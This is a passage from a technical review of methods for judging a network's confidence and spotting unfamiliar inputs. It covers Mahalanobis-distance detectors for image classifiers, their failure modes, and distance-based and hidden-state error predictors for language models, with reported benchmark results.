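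The experiments compared attribution-based confidence only with a calibrated scaling model, which corrects the network's own outputs. Jha and colleagues did not run the trust score or DkNN, although they proposed their method partly because those two need training data. They also did not report an AUROC for telling right predictions from wrong ones. The paper therefore shows that attribution-based confidence is convenient, but it does not show that the method is better than looking up neighbours.

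The method mainly saves storage, and it needs a lot of computation. With 50 steps of integrated gradients and 100 altered inputs, one prediction takes 151 forward passes, including the original one, and 50 backward passes. On ResNet-50, the forward passes alone need about 600 billion multiplications, more than 200 times as many as an exact neighbour search through ImageNet. The altered inputs can go through the network as a batch, so the delay need not grow in proportion to the computation.

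### One average per class

A developer who has the training data can summarise it before releasing the network. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, keep the average representation of each class and one covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together around those averages. If $f(x)$ is the penultimate-layer representation, $N_c$ the number of training examples in class $c$ and $N$ the total, then

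$$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top$$

The score of a new input is its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, with the sign reversed so that familiar inputs score high:

$$M(x) = -\min_c\, \bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \bigl(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\bigr)$$

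The inverse covariance gives more weight to differences in directions where examples of the same class vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 within each class. An input that is 2 units from the class average in only the first feature has a squared distance of 1, while an input that is 2 units away in only the second has a squared distance of 16.

For ImageNet and ResNet-50, the 1,000 class averages take 8.2 megabytes and the covariance matrix takes 16.8. Together they take 25 megabytes, which is a quarter of the size of the network and about 1/420 of the 10.5 gigabytes needed for all the training representations. Lee and colleagues also add new classes without retraining the network, by computing each new class's average and updating the covariance.

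Lee and colleagues justify the formula by showing that if each class has a normal distribution with the same covariance, the class probabilities take exactly the form of a softmax on a linear layer. This extends the simplified case of round clusters to stretched ones. But a network can have a softmax output without its representations being normally distributed, and they say only that the representations "might" be.

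As with round clusters, comparing the distances to the class averages would give mostly the same information as the logits. The summary adds the input's distance from all the classes, which is more useful for spotting unfamiliar inputs than for finding ordinary mistakes.

Lee and colleagues trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 and measured how many SVHN house numbers each score detected while accepting 95% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

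| Score | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 54.5% |
| With several layers combined | 91.5% |
| With a small change to the input | 92.3% |
| With both additions | 96.4% |

The change to the input nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the score, which tends to raise it more for familiar pictures. Both additions have settings, which Lee and colleagues chose using 1,000 pictures from each of the two datasets, so the detector had already been tuned on house numbers. When they chose the settings using adversarial examples instead, detection fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. With the same network trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. The simple distance needs no unfamiliar pictures, but the best results from 2018 depended heavily on them.

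### When a class is not one cluster

An average can represent a class badly. Suppose half of the cats in a training set have a representation near 0 and the other half near 10. Their average is 5, where there are no cats. A new picture at 5 has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, so it scores as more familiar than typical cats at 0 and 10, which have a squared distance of about 1. The distance to the nearest stored cat would correctly rank the new picture as less familiar, because that distance is about 5 for the new picture and close to zero for the typical cats.

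Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found a more specific problem on ImageNet. In many networks, the length of the representation varies much more, both within and between classes, than a normal distribution with a shared covariance would allow. In one such network, inputs with short representations got small distances whether or not they were familiar. Pictures of a single colour activate the network only weakly, so they can be mistaken for familiar inputs. To correct this, Müller and Hein scale every representation to length 1 before computing the averages and the covariance. The table gives the false positive rate in per cent, averaged over five collections of unfamiliar pictures.

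| Network | Softmax confidence | Neighbour distance | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 43.4 | 40.0 | 41.6 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B/16 (augreg) | 46.5 | 54.3 | 25.7 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 72.0 | 67.8 | 49.5 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50, contrastive training | 54.0 | 47.0 | 95.5 | 44.5 |
| Average of 44 networks | 52.7 | 48.9 | 42.5 | 34.9 |

On the contrastive network, the unscaled distance did no better than random scores, and scaling eliminated the neighbour distance's advantage. Müller and Hein write that their version beat the neighbour distance in every case, but there was one exception on CIFAR-100, a 34-layer network, with rates of 74.4% for the neighbour distance and 74.5% for theirs. On the ImageNet networks, using 25 megabytes of averages and covariance detected unfamiliar pictures better than searching through individual examples.

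Scaling doesn't turn two clusters into one, and newer methods such as *MahaVar* (2026) still assume one normal distribution per class. These results suggest that on ImageNet, badly scaled representations were a larger problem than classes that split into several clusters. A dataset with broader classes, such as "healthy" and "ill", might give a different result.

Some failures affect both methods that store training examples and methods that store only summaries of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes a network trained only on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, with an accuracy of 95%. Its representations of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats. Its training had not required it to tell the two apart, so storing every training picture of a cat would not have helped.

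*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that the neighbour distance and the Mahalanobis distance also fail in networks trained on a single narrow domain, where a few directions contain 80% to 95% of the variation. It argues that these directions dominate both distances. This explains the failure of the neighbour distance better than that of the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse covariance and so gives less weight to directions with a large variance.

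### Distances inside language models

The summary approach can also be used when a language model's training text is unavailable. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, use the model's own answers instead. They collect its answers to a set of prompts, keep those that meet a standard of correctness, and compute the average and covariance of their token representations at each layer. For a new answer, they measure each token's Mahalanobis distance from that average and take the mean over the tokens. The result measures how far the answer is from the model's correct answers rather than from its training text.

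Choosing good answers and measuring tokens separately both mattered a great deal. Distances based on one averaged representation per answer usually ranked answers no better than chance. The best versions also subtract the distance to a set of background texts and use a linear regression to predict quality from the distances at all layers and the probability of the answer.

The table shows prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The ratio is 0 if rejecting the most doubtful answers helps no more than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it helps as much as possible. In the last column, the regression had no training examples from the dataset being evaluated.

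| Dataset | Answer probability | Distances and probability | The same, trained on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The gains on MMLU and MedQUAD are large, but part of them may come from training on labelled answers, which the plain probability does not use. When the training examples from the test dataset were left out, the method did worse than the plain probability on two of the four datasets. Another way of combining the distances with the probability did better without them, scoring 0.28 on TruthfulQA and 0.77 on MMLU. A hospital would still need labelled answers to questions like its own, though a few hundred were nearly enough on most datasets. The method added 5% to 8% to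 the time needed to produce an answer, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that generate several answers and compare them.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a trust score. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a token's features to those of correct predictions and to those of incorrect ones, and uses both distances to adjust the model's confidence.

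A broader comparison, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 46 uncertainty scores, including some based on Mahalanobis distance, track hallucinations on three models and four datasets. Hallucinations here are statements unsupported by the given context or by what the model should know. The link between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely with the task and the model, and was often weak. The three models, two versions of Llama 2 and a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, are now old.

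### Predicting errors from representations

A developer can also skip distances and train a small model to predict errors from the representations, much as ConfidNet does for image classifiers. For a language model whose representations have 4,096 numbers, a logistic regression has 4,097 weights and takes up about 16 kilobytes. It needs labelled examples of right and wrong answers only during training.

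Such predictors often do well alone, but that doesn't show how much they add to information the user already has. To measure this, Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, started with a baseline that combines the text of the question and answer, features such as length and format, token probabilities, and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a score computed from the model's hidden states at 70% of its depth.

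The experiments used two tasks from computer security. In the open-ended task, the model had to name the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The other task was multiple choice. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors.

| Model | Task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
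| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

Hidden states detected errors much better in the open-ended task than in multiple choice, but they improved on the baseline much less. The open-ended baseline was already close to perfect, partly because the catalogue number alone detected Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983. For Llama, hidden states closed similar shares of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, about a seventh in the open-ended task and a sixth in multiple choice.

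The gain also depends on how good the baseline is. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the gain was 0.060 when the baseline included only the text of the chosen option, and 0.039 when Li and colleagues added the model's full response, so some of what the hidden states seemed to contribute was also available in the written response. The open-ended labels are also narrow. A real catalogue number counts as correct even if it is for the wrong weakness, so a predictor trained on these labels learns to recognise invented numbers rather than wrong answers in general.
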